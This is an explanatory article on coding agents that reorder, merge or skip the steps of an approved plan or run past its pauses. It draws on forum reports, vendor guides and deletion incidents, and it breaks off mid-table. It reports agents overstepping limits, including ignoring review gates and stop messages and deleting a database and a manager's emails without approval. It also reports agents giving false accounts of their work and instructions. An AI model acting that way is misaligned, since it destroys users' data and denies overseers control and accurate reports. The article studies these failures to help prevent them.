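# Coding agents that reorder or merge the steps of an approved plan

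## How an agent carries out a plan, and when the order of steps matters

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands on a computer. For larger jobs, many people have the agent write a plan first. The user reads the plan, perhaps changes it, and approves it before the agent alters anything. The agent departs from the approved plan if, without the user's consent, it runs the steps in another order, runs two at once, combines several into one command, leaves one out, or continues past a point where it should have waited.

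Plenty of departures do no harm. Others destroy something that the agreed order was protecting. Both kinds can occur in a job as small as this one, the removal of an old table from a database:

- A: back up the database.
- B: restore the backup on another machine and check it.
- C: the user confirms.
- D: drop (permanently delete) the old table.
- E: update the documentation.

### The agent loop

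A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it supplies its instructions, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, calls this software the "agentic harness", or harness for short.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a message to the user, which ends the cycle, or makes a tool call, which is a request that the harness perform an action such as running a command. The harness performs the action, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The full record of actions and results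 is called the run's trajectory.

Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass through the loop, the model runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and on the fourth it reports that they pass. The model chose each action based on its context, the text available to it at that moment, and did not follow a sequence that someone had set beforehand.

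The third pass in this example contains two tool calls. When a model requests several calls at once, Claude Code can run the read-only ones together, but it runs those that change something one after another. The model writes all the requests before it sees any of the results. This is fine for an edit and a test run. But if the model requests B and D in one pass, the harness checks the backup and then drops the table, in the planned order. It drops the table even if the check prints a count of zero rows, because the model has no chance to read the count first.

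An order constraint can require either that one step finish before another begins, or that the agent also know the result of the first step before it begins the next. The latter is stricter, and the sequence of commands alone doesn't show whether the agent has met it.

### What the user's approval changes

Several products have a plan mode, in which the agent may investigate but not build. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and the harness blocks edits until the user approves. (It doesn't block them in an interactive terminal session where the user has made a mode without permission checks available.) Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar mode for the CoCo Desktop agent, which can run only read-only commands and database queries while planning and typically produces three to eight ordered steps. Cursor's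 *Plan Mode* describes how the user edits the plan in chat or as a file, then clicks to build it. The command-line version of Copilot shows the plan in a panel for review (GitHub, 2026). In xAI's Grok Build, the user reviews the plan even if they have turned on automatic approval for everything else.

The user approves the plan before the agent makes its first change, but there is usually no similar check between one step and the next. When a Claude Code user approves a plan, the session leaves plan mode and enters the permission mode the user picked. The options include approving each edit by hand and auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic describes the classifier as blocking actions that go beyond the request, reach unrecognised infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile content, but does not mention it tracking which step of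 the plan the agent has reached.

As for the plan itself, after approval it is usually just text. Snowflake's Build button gives the agent back its full access, attaches the plan file "as context" and starts it on the steps in order. Armin Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, went through Claude Code's implementation and found that a plan was a markdown file, meaning plain text with simple formatting, with no further structure. On leaving plan mode the agent read the file back and worked from it. (At that time Ronacher also found that only prompts kept the agent from editing during planning; the block that Anthropic now documents is firmer.)

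The steps of an approved plan sit in the model's context alongside file contents, error messages and everything else the run has produced. They influence what the model does next, often strongly, but the harness does not ordinarily block step four if step two has not been done. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the plans in agents' instructions "advisory" for this reason.

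A plan can also exist in more than one version, and approving it does not settle which version the model will act on. One Cursor user, in a bug report titled *Models ignore manual plan edits*, reported correcting some file paths in a saved plan and giving the agent the full plan, but the agent still put documents in the old locations. This is a single report, and the cause is unclear.

Claude Code has one partial exception to this. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the auto-mode classifier treats the sentence as a boundary and blocks matching actions until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the working model judges that the condition has been met. This is a proper barrier, but Anthropic points out that it can be lost. The classifier finds the boundary by re-reading the conversation, and when a long conversation nears the model's limit, the harness compacts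 it by replacing older messages with a summary, which may leave out the user's sentence. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee, but a deny rule blocks the action at every stage, so in the database job the user would have to remove it when it was time for D. The documented protection covers boundaries that the user states in conversation, and it may not cover a pause that appears only in a plan the agent wrote.

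### To-do lists and subagents

Some agents keep a to-do list while they work. In Codex, the `update_plan` tool stores an ordered list of steps, each with a status, and the harness shows it to the user. *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026) explains that the list is useful mainly because it survives compaction, after which an agent might otherwise repeat finished steps. In Claude Code's equivalent, each item goes from pending to in progress to completed.

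In both products, the model changes the status. A tick next to B shows that the model marked B as done, which is weaker evidence than the output of the check. The lists are also becoming less common. A change on 31 August 2026 turned the Codex tool off by default. According to Anthropic, Claude Code provides list tools by default only with Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer models keep track of long jobs without them. That may well be true, but users lose one way to see the agent's progress. With the Codex tool off, a plan on screen doesn't change after approval, however much of the work is done.

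Subagents complicate the picture more. A subagent is a separate run of a model that the main agent starts to do part of the work. In Claude Code, as Anthropic explains, it normally begins with a fresh context and does not see the conversation so far. The main agent writes it a task message, and the subagent works from that message along with the project's standing instructions. If the message leaves out "do not touch the old table until the user has confirmed", the subagent has no way of knowing. (A fork, which starts with a copy of the conversation, is the exception.)

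By default, subagents run in the background, so the main agent can do other work and be notified of the result later. Subagents have no tool for asking the user questions, although the harness passes on their permission requests. A subagent could do step B, but the main agent would then have to delay step C until the subagent reported back. For work in several stages, Anthropic suggests that the user ask for subagents to run in sequence.

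### Five kinds of departure

| Departure | What happens | In the database job |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Every step runs separately, but in another sequence | The agent asks for confirmation before it has checked the backup |
| Parallel running | A step starts while an earlier one is still under way | The main agent drops the table while a subagent is restoring the backup |
| Merging | One action performs several steps | One command makes the backup and drops the table |
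| Skipping | The agent never does one of its steps | The agent makes a backup and never restores it |
| Running past a pause | The agent goes on without the answer it was to wait for | The agent drops the table before the user has confirmed |

Halfway through a run, a skipped step looks the same as a postponed one, and only the end of the trajectory shows which it was. A pause differs from the other steps because only the user can complete it, by giving the confirmation (C). An agent has run past the pause if it never asks for confirmation, or if it asks and carries on without a reply. It has also run past the pause if it treats the user's approval of the whole plan as the confirmation, because the user gave that approval before there was a backup and so couldn't have based it on the result of the check.

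Merging steps differs from running them in parallel, though both compress the work. The parts of a merged command may still run strictly one after the other, but there is no longer a gap between them in which the model can read a result, the harness can inspect the next request and the user can step in. Merging steps that are not adjacent also departs from the planned sequence. If A and D become one action, then B and C, which were planned between them, must run too late or not at all.

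### What an order can protect

A later step often depends on what an earlier one finds. A plan can include a check but not its result, because the user approves the plan before the agent runs the check. For example, a plan might be to back up a table, test the backup by restoring it, and then ask the user to confirm deleting the original. If the restored copy lacks half its rows, the agent should make another backup before asking the user to confirm the deletion.

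An earlier step can also make a later one reversible. If an agent drops the wrong database table, the user can restore it from a tested backup, but without a backup the rows are lost. Swapping two steps may cause permanent loss in a database but only a nuisance in a folder of source code. Claude Code, for example, saves a snapshot of each file before editing it so the user can undo the edits, but Anthropic warns that it can't do this for actions on databases, outside services or deployed systems.

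Order also matters when a person must consent between steps. If the agent checks that the copy works before asking to delete anything, the user's consent is informed by the result. If the agent asks before the check, the user may still agree, but without knowing whether the copy works.

The last reason order can matter is that people may be using the system while the agent works on it. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a training lesson, includes a sample plan for a web portal where customers can look up the status of an insurance claim. Its "order of work" is to add the address that supplies the status, then build the panel that displays it, then put the panel in the portal's navigation. The lesson gives no reason for this order, but if each step goes live as the agent finishes it, starting with the navigation would give customers a link to a page that does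 not exist. If all three steps go live together, the order won't matter to customers. The database job depends on a similar unstated assumption, that no program still reads the old table. If one does, D will break it even with a good backup, so the plan needs another step before D.

### Which orders are safe

Five steps can follow one another in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. In the database job A, B, C and D form a chain, in which each needs the one before it. E depends on nothing and nothing depends on it. The chain allows only one arrangement of its four members, and E can go in front of it, behind it or into any of the three gaps, which leaves five safe orders:

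- E A B C D
- A E B C D
- A B E C D
- A B C E D
- A B C D E

A set of constraints like this is a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps but not others. Of the ten pairs here, the six within the chain have a fixed order, and the four that involve E can run in either order.

Leaving out a constraint greatly increases the number of allowed orders. Of the 120 possible orders, 60 satisfy the rule "back up before you delete". Requiring the check to come between the backup and the deletion reduces the number to 20. Also requiring the user's confirmation to come between the check and the deletion leaves only the five safe orders. An agent that remembers only to back up before deleting could therefore still follow any of 55 unsafe orders.

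A numbered list doesn't show that other steps depend on B coming second, while E's place at fifth is a matter of taste, so the agent has to infer this. The agent is right to infer that it can move E forward. Doing so is useful because restoring a large backup can take an hour, and the agent can write the documentation meanwhile. Judged strictly against the written list, four of the five safe orders would count as departures, though none of them puts any data at risk.

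Whether even E can be moved depends on what the new documentation states. If it states that the table no longer exists, publishing it before D would mislead colleagues, so the list has only one safe order. Whoever writes the plan is usually best placed to know this and could make it clear by adding a phrase such as "at any time" or "only after D".

A harness can also store the dependencies between steps. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which several agents share a task list. An agent cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, but unrelated tasks can go ahead in parallel. If the chain were entered as dependencies, one agent could work on E while D stayed locked. The lock enforces only the order of the steps, because it opens when the earlier task is marked "completed". It would open even if that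 task was a check that found the backup useless.

### When the backup and the deletion become one command

Suppose the database runs on the PostgreSQL system and the agent, wanting to save a step, merges A and D:

`pg_dump shop > shop.sql && psql shop -c "DROP TABLE old_orders"`

The first half writes a copy of the database to a file. The second half drops the table, and the `&&` between them lets it run only if the first half reported success. This looks careful, because the table stays in place if the backup program crashes or the disk is full.

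But success here means only that the program finished without reporting an error. It would also do that if the agent had backed up a test database with a similar name, or had used an option that saves the tables' structure but not their rows. If the agent also sends the output through a compression program, the shell (the program that runs typed commands) by default reports only whether the compression succeeded, even if the backup failed. Restoring the file on another machine and looking at the rows would expose any of these faults. That check is still possible after the merged command runs, but by then the original table is gone and it is too late to act on a bad result.

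Merging the backup and the deletion into one command also means the user can't check the backup before confirming the deletion. A harness that asks for permission does so before the command starts, when there is no backup file to examine. A user who recognises the backup at the start of the line and approves the command also approves the deletion. The model receives the output only after both steps have ended. The trajectory still shows the backup before the deletion, so anyone who checks it against the "back up before you delete" rule will find nothing wrong.

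Merging A with B would have been harmless. A single command that makes the backup, restores it elsewhere and prints a comparison of the rows ends before anything irreversible happens, and both the model and the user can read the result before D. The danger of a command therefore depends less on how many steps it contains than on whether somebody needed to look at a result, or give an answer, between those steps. In the database job that point is C, a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person or a test allows it to go on.

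## Documented cases

Coding agents do not always stop at a checkpoint written into a plan. The clearest published example is *Plans not being executed faithfully in auto mode*, in which AndrewCurioso, a user of the code editor Cursor, described three plans from the same two days. The user made each plan with the model picker on Auto, which lets Cursor choose the model, and then switched to build. (Claude Code's auto mode is unrelated and concerns permissions.) The user wrote that the agent had lately been using subagents and "executing the whole plan at once".

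- The agent was supposed to reproduce a bug on the user's own machine, to confirm that it occurred there as well as in production, and only then fix it. It skipped the confirmation entirely.
- The agent was supposed to do the first few steps and then wait while the user did some work by hand. It carried on although the user had not done that work.
- The agent was supposed to run a script by hand before it changed the build pipeline, the automated system that builds and tests each change to the code. The user wanted to see the script work without losing time to the pipeline. The agent changed the pipeline anyway.

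The agent left out a step in the bug plan and the pause in the plan with the manual work. The script plan is harder to classify because the user doesn't say whether the agent ran the script afterwards, which would be reordering, or never ran it, which would be skipping a step.

None of this destroyed data, but the order mattered. If the program works after the agent changes the code but nobody reproduced the bug first, the user has to undo the fix and start again to find out whether the fix worked or the bug never occurred on that machine.

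It is less clear whether the agent ran steps simultaneously. In at least one of the three builds, the to-do list showed its first item in progress for a long time and then every item as done. Subagents working in parallel would produce that display, but so would a model that did the steps one by one and updated the list late. The user was not watching closely and couldn't reproduce the problem reliably.

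A member of Cursor's staff replied that Auto can pick a different model between sessions, and that models "differ a lot" in how strictly they follow order and pauses. This would explain why the plan with the manual step had worked "flawlessly" when the user chose Claude. The staff member suggested choosing a trusted model for such builds, or telling the agent in the build prompt to go strictly in order, without subagents, and to stop after a given step. The staff member also suggested splitting the plan at the manual step and sending the rest as a follow-up request, adding that the builder tries to finish every to-do in one pass, so a "wait" inside the plan "won't hold it".

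That can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of wait did work with Claude. A pause that works only with some models is a poor safeguard when the software chooses the model. In the database job, splitting the plan would mean approving only the backup and its check, reading the result, then asking for the deletion in a new message. The agent could still go too far, but the deletion would no longer be on its list. The reply was a general explanation, not a diagnosis, and the staff member asked for the identifier of a failed run to investigate.

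### Phases run without a pause

In *5.3 Codex ignore instructions in rules and plan asking it to stop*, another Cursor user reported telling the agent, in both the plan and the project's standing rules, to check in after each phase. Each time, GPT Codex 5.3 tried to implement the whole plan without pausing. The user described its predecessor, 5.2, as "arguably the best at adhering to rules".

The model's own account was that it had an instruction to "complete all tasks", which overrode the user's. The user asked whether Cursor's harness contained such an instruction. Staff called the behaviour a known issue with some models, but asked for a screenshot of the supposed instruction, and the thread never establishes that it existed. (A user of oh-my-pi, another coding agent, also saw an agent ignore the review gates in a plan.)

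Staff recommended using stricter wording, requesting only step 1, or switching to another model. They also recommended Plan mode, which is odd advice for a user who wanted a review between phases. Another participant had found that forbidding the agent to continue past phase 1 worked less well than setting a condition, such as starting phase 2 only when the user "explicitly says continue".

The user later wrote that the rules had been explicit all along and that the problem had stopped, apparently because of an update that nobody identified. The complaint is good evidence about one model in one version of Cursor in early 2026, but weak evidence about anything later.

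In *Agents refusing to follow instructions*, a user of the grok-code model asked for phase 1 and got phases 2 and 3 as well. The user said that the agent had started doing this within the previous 48 hours and now ignored about 30% of requests to stop after a step, though that figure sounds like an impression rather than a count. Cursor's staff had called the Codex behaviour a known issue, but here they described running on without stopping as "basically by design" and said that if the agent does three phases, it "believes that's part of completing the task". They also acknowledged similar reports of agents ignoring rules. A user who writes "do phase 1" and a company that builds an autonomous agent may have different ideas of where the task ends.

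### Questions that closed on a timer

In some cases the model stopped to ask the user a question, and the harness then prompted it to continue without an answer. In version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, which Anthropic released on 1 July 2026, if the user had not answered a question after 60 seconds, the harness returned a message that there had been no response, and the agent continued (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). In one of Alders's sessions, the agent then wrote, "The user stepped away. I'll proceed with best judgment."

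The release notes did not mention the change. A user filed a complaint on 2 July, which drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments, and on 3 July Anthropic released a version that waited for an answer by default. Alders had Claude do much of the research behind this timeline and advises readers to check anything they rely on. The session text, however, is first-hand. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) also gives a first-hand account, and reports that the agent chose its own answer three times in one day. The post is dated 9 July, so its author was presumably still running an older version.

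Thariq, the Claude Code team member who made the change, explained on Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly holding up long jobs. Thariq apologised, agreed that the timer should have been optional from the start, and added that the question tool was never intended as a safety gate, although some users had come to treat it as one. For those users the timer removed a checkpoint. If the agent had used this tool to ask for confirmation before dropping the old table, it could have dropped the table while the user was away, unless a separate permission rule blocked the command.

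This is a rare case in which someone states efficiency as a motive, and the motive is a developer's, not the agent's. When an agent skips or combines steps, the claim that it did so to save time is usually an observer's guess.

Cursor had a similar timer. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user with a build from 15 June 2026 complained that the question panel could expire while they were still typing. Staff replied that recent builds had no such timer. The user then tested an untouched panel, a half-typed answer, and an option selected but not submitted. All three timed out, and each time the harness sent the agent the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", which would appear in the trajectory as a decision the user never made. Staff accepted that this should not happen and passed the problem to the engineers.

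OpenAI's Codex can also close a question in its Plan mode after 60 seconds if the request carries an optional time limit, according to Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a software vendor's blog post. In *Agent proceeds with option B without waiting for explicit user choice*, a user of another agent describes being offered options A, B and C. Before the user could reply, an automatic "auto-continue" message arrived, and the agent treated it as a signal to go ahead with B. In all of these cases, the agent continued past a pause. Unlike in the Codex 5.3 case, the model had asked, and better obedience to the plan would not have been enough to fix the problem.

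### Missing steps and missing approvals

Skipped steps are harder to notice than skipped pauses, because a skipped step produces no action to notice. In *How to ensure Claude actually follows through on a plan*, Kothari describes giving Claude Code a 12-step plan. The agent reported that it was done, but steps 4, 7 and 11 were missing from the files, with no error or warning. This happened three times before Kothari, who runs a company that sells workflow software, built a check against it.

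Kothari's main explanation is that compaction removes the details of the plan, at around the sixth or seventh step of a ten-step plan. This is plausible for steps 7 and 11 but fits step 4 less well, since the agent should have reached step 4 while the full plan was still in its context. Kothari also suggests that the model's attention to the plan weakens over a long run even before compaction. That could explain step 4, but the article contains no log that would distinguish between the two explanations.

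Several other complaints resemble departures from an approved plan, but the user had not approved the plan. Cursor's staff confirmed in *AI implementing plans without acceptance* that Plan Mode could start making changes before the user had accepted anything. The agent in that case also falsely attributed to the user an instruction to implement the plan. In *Plan gets executed even if I didn't ask for it*, staff called the same fault a known bug. *GPT-5.3 Codex Spark jumps over Plan mode* describes another model running a plan while the editor was still in Plan mode.

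In *Cursor ignores rules and policies*, the user's tickets had a field for an approval date, but the agent began work without approval. In *Gemini 3 Pro*, a user recounts asking Google's model of that name whether it knew that it had a browser subagent for checking changes. The model did not answer and went on with the plan, on the grounds that "The user approved the fixes". *Claude Code Bug Let Planning Tool Execute Destructive Code Changes Without Consent* relays a claim that a planning tool returned a false approval, but it is a second-hand account of a single bug report.

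In these cases, the agent started work before planning was done, though it may have carried out the steps within the plan in the right order.

Agents can also stick to a plan for too long. In *Codex “Stop” works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*, a user reports stopping a run and entering new constraints. The agent then went back to the old plan and repeated a step that kept running out of memory. The user suspected that the old run had never really ended. The agent followed the original plan but ignored the user's updated instructions, much like the Cursor agent that kept using file paths the user had already corrected.

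### What nobody has counted

People post on forums when an agent ignores their plan, but rarely when it follows the steps in order. These threads therefore show that each kind of failure happens. They can't show how often, because nobody knows how many plans ran as agreed. The 384 reactions to the Claude Code timer measure how many people disliked a default setting, so they can't be used to estimate how many agents moved past a question that mattered.

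The same forum also contains the opposite complaint. In *Agents executing a plan say they will do something then don't*, a Cursor user described agents that stalled at about step 5 of a plan with some twenty steps. The agents repeatedly said they were continuing, then ended the message without doing any work. This user's version of Cursor was built on 13 January 2026, three days after the version in the grok-code complaint, in which the agent would not stop. Reading only one of the two threads would therefore give a wrong idea of how Cursor's agents behaved. Staff also advised this user to split the plan, into chunks of five to seven steps.

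Controlled tests have not yet measured how often coding agents reorder or merge the steps of an approved plan, but a related benchmark exists. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) summarises AuthorizationBench, an October 2026 benchmark in which researchers recorded 6,864 runs by agents in ten everyday domains, including software development. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent did at least one thing its user had not authorised. According to the article, the researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the figure does not show how often this happens in daily use. The benchmark also measured only whether agents exceeded their authority, and an agent can do every step in the wrong order without doing so.

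### Was there an order to break?

A coding agent's failure counts as a broken plan only if the user and the agent had agreed on a sequence of steps and the agent departed from it. The best-known failures of coding agents in 2026 are deletions, and most of them do not meet this test.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in nine seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the database to "fix" it. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company recovered its data two days later. Asked to explain, the agent wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything". It had broken a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. By this account, there was no agreed sequence of steps, so the failure was one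 of permission rather than step order.

In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One of its jobs was to rebuild a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, attributes the error to a clean-up script the agent had written. These articles all rely on the one developer's account, so they don't corroborate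 one another.

In that account, the agent made a technical mistake within one of its jobs, and nothing suggests that it did the jobs in the wrong order. A better plan might still have saved the files, and commenters on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup. But nobody had set a rule to back up first, so the agent can't have broken one.

Other deletions in 2026 also involved the wrong files or missing permission rather than reordered or merged steps. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion caused by a collision between variables. In both cases, the agent deleted the wrong files. *cluster tracker*, a third-party list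 of Claude Code problems, includes a deletion of about 120 GB after the main agent treated a subagent's recommendation as authorisation. That was a failure of permission, but the same mistake could lead an agent to skip a checkpoint that requires the user's approval.

One documented case involves email rather than code. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. On 23 February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* gives the agreed order as suggest, wait for approval and then act. The agent acted first. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200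 emails. In the terms used for coding agents, it skipped a step and did not stop at a pause meant to protect the emails.

Yue attributed the deletions to compaction. The workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the harness compacted the conversation and lost the instruction to wait. Anthropic warns of this danger for boundaries stated in conversation. Compaction probably explains how the deletions began, but not why they continued. Screenshots on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog show Yue telling the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it carried on. Those messages were new, so the loss of an older instruction can't explain why the agent didn't follow them. Yue was not certain of the cause either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when somebody suggested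 other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but "Maybe I missed something".

Yue later asked whether the agent remembered being told not to act without approval. According to SmarterArticles, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This conflicts with Yue's own explanation that the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that Yue's question restated the rule, and the model produced an apology to fit.

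The same caution applies to the PocketOS "confession", to the Cursor agent that agreed it had disobeyed three plans, and to the "complete all tasks" instruction that GPT Codex 5.3 reported. A model can describe its failure accurately, particularly if the trajectory is still in its context, but it can explain the failure just as fluently with no record of the cause. Even an agent's plain statements about what it has done can be wrong. The cluster tracker lists a Claude Code session in which the agent said it had dispatched 39 agents, but the session log showed five.

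## Why agents run steps early, together or not at all

An agent's own account of why it broke a plan is poor evidence of the cause. One possible cause is that the harness's instructions can contradict a pause in the plan. Running steps in parallel can also prevent the agent from using one step's result to change the next. Training may also teach models that some steps aren't worth the effort. There is fairly direct evidence for contradictory instructions and for the mechanics of parallel calls, but the role of training is mostly conjecture.

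### Instructions to keep going

In *Enforce review checkpoints with user in plan*, freddydumont, a user of the coding agent oh-my-pi, describes approving plans that touched a lot of code. If the agent went wrong early, the user could stop it only by watching and interrupting it, so they asked for pauses between units of work. The agent wrote these into the plan, including the line "stop and request user review before starting Unit 2" and a condition that the user review each unit's changes before the next unit began. It then carried on to the end of the plan without stopping.

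When the user asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had seen conflicting directives and had chosen the wrong one. It listed four directives that it had ranked above the plan. The first was that the user had approved the plan and the agent had to execute it at once. Another was "You MUST keep going until complete." The other two forbade the agent to ask for confirmation or to hand back incomplete work. The agent had taken the four to mean "continuous execution to completion".

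The agent's list is better evidence than its explanation, because a model can copy such a list from its context and anyone who can read the harness's prompt can check it. But the agent came up with its reason for not stopping only after the user asked, and it might have given the same reason if it had overlooked the review gates. The user also blamed the plan-mode prompts, and proposed a "supervised mode" that would insert the checkpoints before the agent started work.

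Cursor's harness probably contains a similar instruction. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, the agent attributed a six-sentence message to the user, who had never written it. The message asked the agent to implement the attached plan and mark the to-dos as in progress "starting with the first one", and added, "Don't stop until you have completed all the to-dos." Cursor's staff said the agent had hallucinated the message, but the user then reproduced the fault in an unrelated project, and the agent quoted the same wording. A model is unlikely to hallucinate the same six sentences twice, so the text most likely comes from the prompt that Cursor sends when a build starts. That would also fit the "complete all tasks" instruction that GPT Codex 5.3 reported to another Cursor user.

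The Cursor text supports the order of the steps but not a pause between them. In the database job, C (the user confirms) would be one of the to-dos, and the agent can't complete it without stopping. An agent that never stops can only mark C done without the user's answer, perhaps by counting the approval of the plan as the confirmation. A conflict like this can explain why agents run past pauses, but not why they would swap or merge steps.

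The wording can't be the whole cause either. Claude paused where one Cursor user's plan required it, and another user found that Codex 5.2 followed the kind of rule that 5.3 ignored. Unless Cursor sent these models different prompts, some of them stopped despite the instruction to continue. Running the same plan with and without that instruction would show how much it matters, but none of these users tried that.

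### Why developers ask for persistence

Developers write such instructions because agents also have the opposite fault. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to the predecessor of its current top model, warns that the model sometimes announces its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. The guide suggests a prompt that begins by telling the model it is operating autonomously and the user "is not watching in real time". Anthropic attributes much of the prompt's effect to this opening.

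The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* likewise instructs the agent to keep working until it has handled the whole task, and to finish with no to-do pending, unless the user "explicitly pauses or redirects" it. It is unclear whether a pause in an approved plan counts, because the agent may have written that line itself. The agent can also mark an item as blocked and ask a question, so it could stop at C and still comply with the prompt.

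Earlier advice had fewer exceptions. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offered a prompt to keep an agent working until it had completely resolved the user's query. An OpenAI cheat sheet suggested telling the agent not to ask a human to confirm its assumptions, because "you can always adjust later". An agent can usually revise source code later, but it usually can't undo dropping a database table.

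The prompts in OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, still ask for a bias towards action, but they tell the agent to stop before anything irreversible or destructive and when the user has a decision to make. Anthropic's current guide has a prompt for Fable 5.1 with a similar exception for destructive actions, and it advises developers to list any other confirmations their product needs. An agent following either company's prompts should stop before D, the deletion. But many of the pauses in the Cursor reports came before work that the user could undo, such as fixing a bug or starting the next phase. Anthropic's prompt tells the agent to take reversible actions without asking, so it could make the agent less likely to pause at those points.

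A companion prompt in the same guide directly requires some reordering. If a question comes up partway through, the agent should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. In the database job, that means updating the documentation (E) while waiting for the user, which is sensible if the agent has identified the dependencies correctly. Under this prompt, an approved plan sets the scope of the work, but there is no instruction to keep the steps in order.

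OpenAI's advice on GPT-5.1 recommends stressing persistence and checking prompts for conflicting instructions. A harness developer can't fully check for conflicts in advance, because an instruction to persist may conflict only with a pause in a plan that the user approves later. Shorter prompts may help, because they leave fewer standing instructions for a plan to conflict with. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models, with no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding evaluations, though such evaluations might not detect a missed pause.

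### Two tool calls in one turn

An agent can also break an order constraint by requesting two steps at once, even if no instruction conflicts with that order. With parallel tool calling, a model reasons once and then writes several calls. *W&D* (2026), a paper on research agents, describes this as condensing several reasoning traces into one, which saves time and text. In the database job, a model that requested B and D together would choose the deletion before it saw the row count, so running the two calls in order wouldn't help.

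Developers warn against batching calls that depend on each other. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample prompt that limits parallel calls to those with no dependencies, and gives the example of a call that needs an earlier result to fill in its parameters. A model can easily notice that kind of dependency, because it can't write the call without the missing value. But `DROP TABLE old_orders` has no missing value, so the model can write it in full without knowing anything about the backup. The backup check determines only whether the model should run the command. Anthropic's one-line prompt for Fable 5.1 is clearer on this, since its instruction is to batch every item that "doesn't depend on another's result".

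The strongest wording in OpenAI's Codex prompt, "Always maximize parallelism", is about reading and searching files, where a wrong guess usually wastes little time. The prompt's general rule also suggests sending to-do updates in parallel with other actions. If the model marks step B as done in the same turn as it requests the check, it does so before seeing the result.

An agent can save turns by batching actions while still accounting for the dependencies between them. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a model trained to plan these dependencies before it groups actions. The model took about two actions per turn, compared with at most 1.1 for the other systems tested. It also had the highest success rate and needed an average of 3.74 turns per task. The tasks involved finding and calling online tools, so the result doesn't show that the method would make an agent stop at a user's checkpoint.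 Some models batch less than they could. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 sometimes makes only one call per turn in coding work, even when the next calls are independent.

A model can also write a program that makes the calls. OpenAI recommends this feature of GPT-5.6 for work that doesn't need "fresh model judgment" between steps. Such a program could restore the backup, compare the row counts and drop the table only if they match. This is safer than two calls written in one turn, because the result of the check affects the deletion. But the program runs only the checks the model wrote into it beforehand. If the row counts matched, it would drop the table even if the backup's contents were garbled. It would also run past C unless it stopped for the user.

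The mechanics are certain, but how often they cause departures in practice is not.

### Gates between subagents

Subagents can run past a pause even when each one does its own job properly. Suppose step C of a plan is a pause to ask the user a question, and the main agent gives steps A and B to one subagent and D and E to another. Neither task message mentions C, so the pause happens only if the main agent waits for the first subagent's report, asks the user, and starts the second subagent after the user answers.

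Advice differs on whether a lead agent should keep working while its subagents run. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 lists idling during that time as something to correct. GSD, a workflow that users can add to several coding agents, requires the main agent in Codex to stop working on the task until its subagents return. The rule is meant to prevent duplicate work and conflicting edits. Both can be right, since a lead agent can usefully do independent work but can't safely start anything that needs the subagents' results.

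GSD handles dependencies by splitting each phase of a project into small plans and grouping them into waves. Each plan normally goes to its own subagent. A plan lists the other plans it depends on, and its wave number is one higher than the highest wave number among those. Plans in the same wave can run in parallel, and the next wave starts when they have all finished. The table below shows the waves if each step of the database job were a plan. The last column shows what happens if the author remembers that D needs a backup but forgets that it also needs the user's confirmation.

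| Step | Depends on | Wave | Wave if D declares only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: back up | nothing | 1 | 1 |
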